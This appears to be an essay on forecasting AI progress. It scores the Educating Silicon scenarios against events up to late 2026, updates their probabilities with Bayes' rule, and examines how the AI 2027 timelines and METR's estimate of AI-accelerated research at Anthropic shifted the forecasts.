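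However, the yearly figure doesn't show a recent slowdown. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, so reaching $81 billion three months later is a pace of only about 2.4-fold a year. Three months is a short period, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a surge within a single month, but it also notes a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply. In the spring, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or fall back to OpenAI's three- or fourfold once it could no longer gain by overtaking its rival. It seems to have fallen back. I would give the recent pace more weight than the yearly total when dating the plateau.

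Coding speed-up is the hardest of these to measure. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

A jump in any indicator can also have several causes. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to make six months of progress in two on the company's own index. Todd offered four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skill at long tasks, and research sped up by AI. He found the first two most plausible, partly because making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Either of those two would imply a return to the old trend. In November, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice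 as fast, mostly because of AI, which makes faster research a much better explanation than it seemed in the spring.

### Scoring the scenarios of February 2024

The four scenarios from Educating Silicon are old enough to compare with events. The essay correctly predicted further progress over the next two years, which it called "all but certain".

The Damp Squib scenario has AI stalling around GPT-4's level, but AI has already gone far beyond that, and a crash would not undo the progress. The scenario also fails its own revenue test, which requires that no company earn more than $1 billion a year from AI once the hype has passed. Anthropic's run rate is $81 billion, although a defender could say that the hype has not passed yet.

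In the Typical Cycle, AI improves only "a bit" beyond GPT-4 before progress stalls. AI that can finish a week's work is hard to reconcile with that, though the scenario's modest effect on daily life still looks about right.

In the Jetsons Pause, AI stalls just short of human level. The scenario's defining feature is that AI is not much good at advancing knowledge on its own, which is contradicted by AI systems having solved famous open problems in mathematics by late 2026. Other parts of the scenario could still happen, including a stall before AI can do everything people can. The last scenario, in which AI reaches human level before the money runs out, fits the evidence best so far.

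Suppose a forecaster judges that the events up to late 2026 had probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 under the four scenarios. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0, 4, 20 and 9. Dividing each of these by their sum, 33, gives the new probabilities in the second row.

| Assumption | Damp Squib | Typical Cycle | Jetsons Pause | The Future is Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the essay | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
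| After the update | 0% | 12% | 61% | 27% |
| Likelihood of 0.2 for the Jetsons Pause | 0% | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| Equal priors of 25% | 0% | 7% | 33% | 60% |

The Jetsons Pause is more probable in the second row, even though the evidence favours human-level AI, because its prior in the essay is four times as high. The order also depends on how much weight the forecaster gives the mathematical proofs, and using a likelihood of 0.2 instead of 0.5 reverses it.

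### When to redraw the scenarios

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the futures on the list, which don't include a world in which AI proves theorems but stalls before it can do most office work. A strict reader might give the Jetsons Pause a likelihood of zero because one of its defining features is wrong, and do the same to the Typical Cycle. Bayes' rule would then put 100% on human-level AI arriving before the money runs out, which is absurd because AI could still stall next year.

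This is a good reason to redraw the set of scenarios. One could split the Jetsons Pause into a scenario where AI excels only at work a computer can check and another where it falls just short of people at nearly everything. The new scenarios need fresh probabilities based on everything known so far. Those probabilities already take into account the proofs that prompted the redrawing, so the forecaster must not update on the proofs again. The old set should stay public with its score, so that a forecaster can't hide mistakes by replacing every failed scenario.

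Reweighting the scenarios is enough when the evidence is merely more likely under some than others. For example, the weight on the Damp Squib can drop to zero.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed for both kinds of reason. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The shift was three and a quarter years if the old model assumed plain exponential growth in time horizons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year change.

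| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Early AI assistance speeds up research less | about 2 years later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute counts as an input | about 1 year later |
| New parameter estimates | about 1 year later |

Of the last year of delay in the forecast, 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. That is the only part the group traces directly to a new measurement of AI. Most of the rest came from fixing the model, including its treatment of diminishing returns and a bug that had inflated its estimate of how much AI would help before AI could fully automate coding. Reading the later date as evidence that AI had slowed down would have been mostly wrong.

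The moves in 2026 went the other way and owed more to data. The table gives each author's median date for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the main reason was faster growth in time horizons. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a harder milestone, an AI that makes human researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). If they are right, that AI will probably arrive before spending levels off.

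They estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, that much acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance. To update, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, which is Bayes' rule applied to simulations. The median date for the milestone in those futures was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, since that implies slower growth between May and November. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

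Filtering has the same weakness as reweighting scenarios, because it assumes that the real future resembles one of the simulated ones. A result that had only a 4% chance under the model should cast doubt on that assumption. Suppose a forecaster starts out 90% confident in the model and thinks the result would have had a 30% chance under some unknown better model. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be 45% confident that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

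They also filtered the simulations on a single speed-up, 1.7, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3- to 3-fold. Smaller speed-ups were much more common than larger ones in their model, so weighting the simulations by how well they fit the whole range would probably give a later date than February 2027. Outsiders also cannot check the parts of METR's evidence that Anthropic redacted.

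### Dated predictions and hindsight

Forecasters who change their minds this often can easily misremember their earlier views, and so can their readers. When the December model came out, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back a prediction of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. If someone gives 2027 a 10% chance and every later year a little less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is several years later.

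Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* supports that defence, because it said when the scenario appeared that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The group's memory would be weak support on its own, as would the note that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added to *AI 2027* in November 2025. The group has also published Kokotajlo's medians for general AI since 2018, which moved from about 2070 to 2027 by the end of 2022 and then back to late 2030 by January 2026.

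Scoring a forecast requires more than a date. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and expressed each result as the speed of actual progress relative to the scenario.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
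| A developer valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Progress on time horizons was either 104% or 66% of the predicted speed, depending on whether it was compared with the trajectory the group had intended or the one it had published by mistake. Forecasters should decide how to average predictions and which trajectory to use before the results are in.

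Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmarks and data centres, while AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the prediction. The objection was fair at the time, since that speed-up matters most to the scenario's later events. METR's November findings have since weakened the objection.

By August the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the least accurate. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means the new figure is not a full track record. The update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

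Scoring each input separately shows where a forecast went wrong. A comment below *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 model. The retrospective found that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, when the real figure was around 200%. Someone who knew only that the final date looked too late might have corrected the wrong input.

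How much a forecast should change after a wrong prediction depends on the reasons behind the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. They have reason to reconsider their timelines when scores are lower than they predicted. Someone who expected human-level AI to take much longer because benchmarks are a poor guide to real work learns much less from the same scores.

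A prediction also needs a stated probability and an agreed way to settle it. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027. But Redwood Research could not tell whether Anthropic considered the outcome more than 50% likely, and warned that outsiders might be slow to learn whether it had happened if the company kept its strongest systems internal.

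Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company already had.
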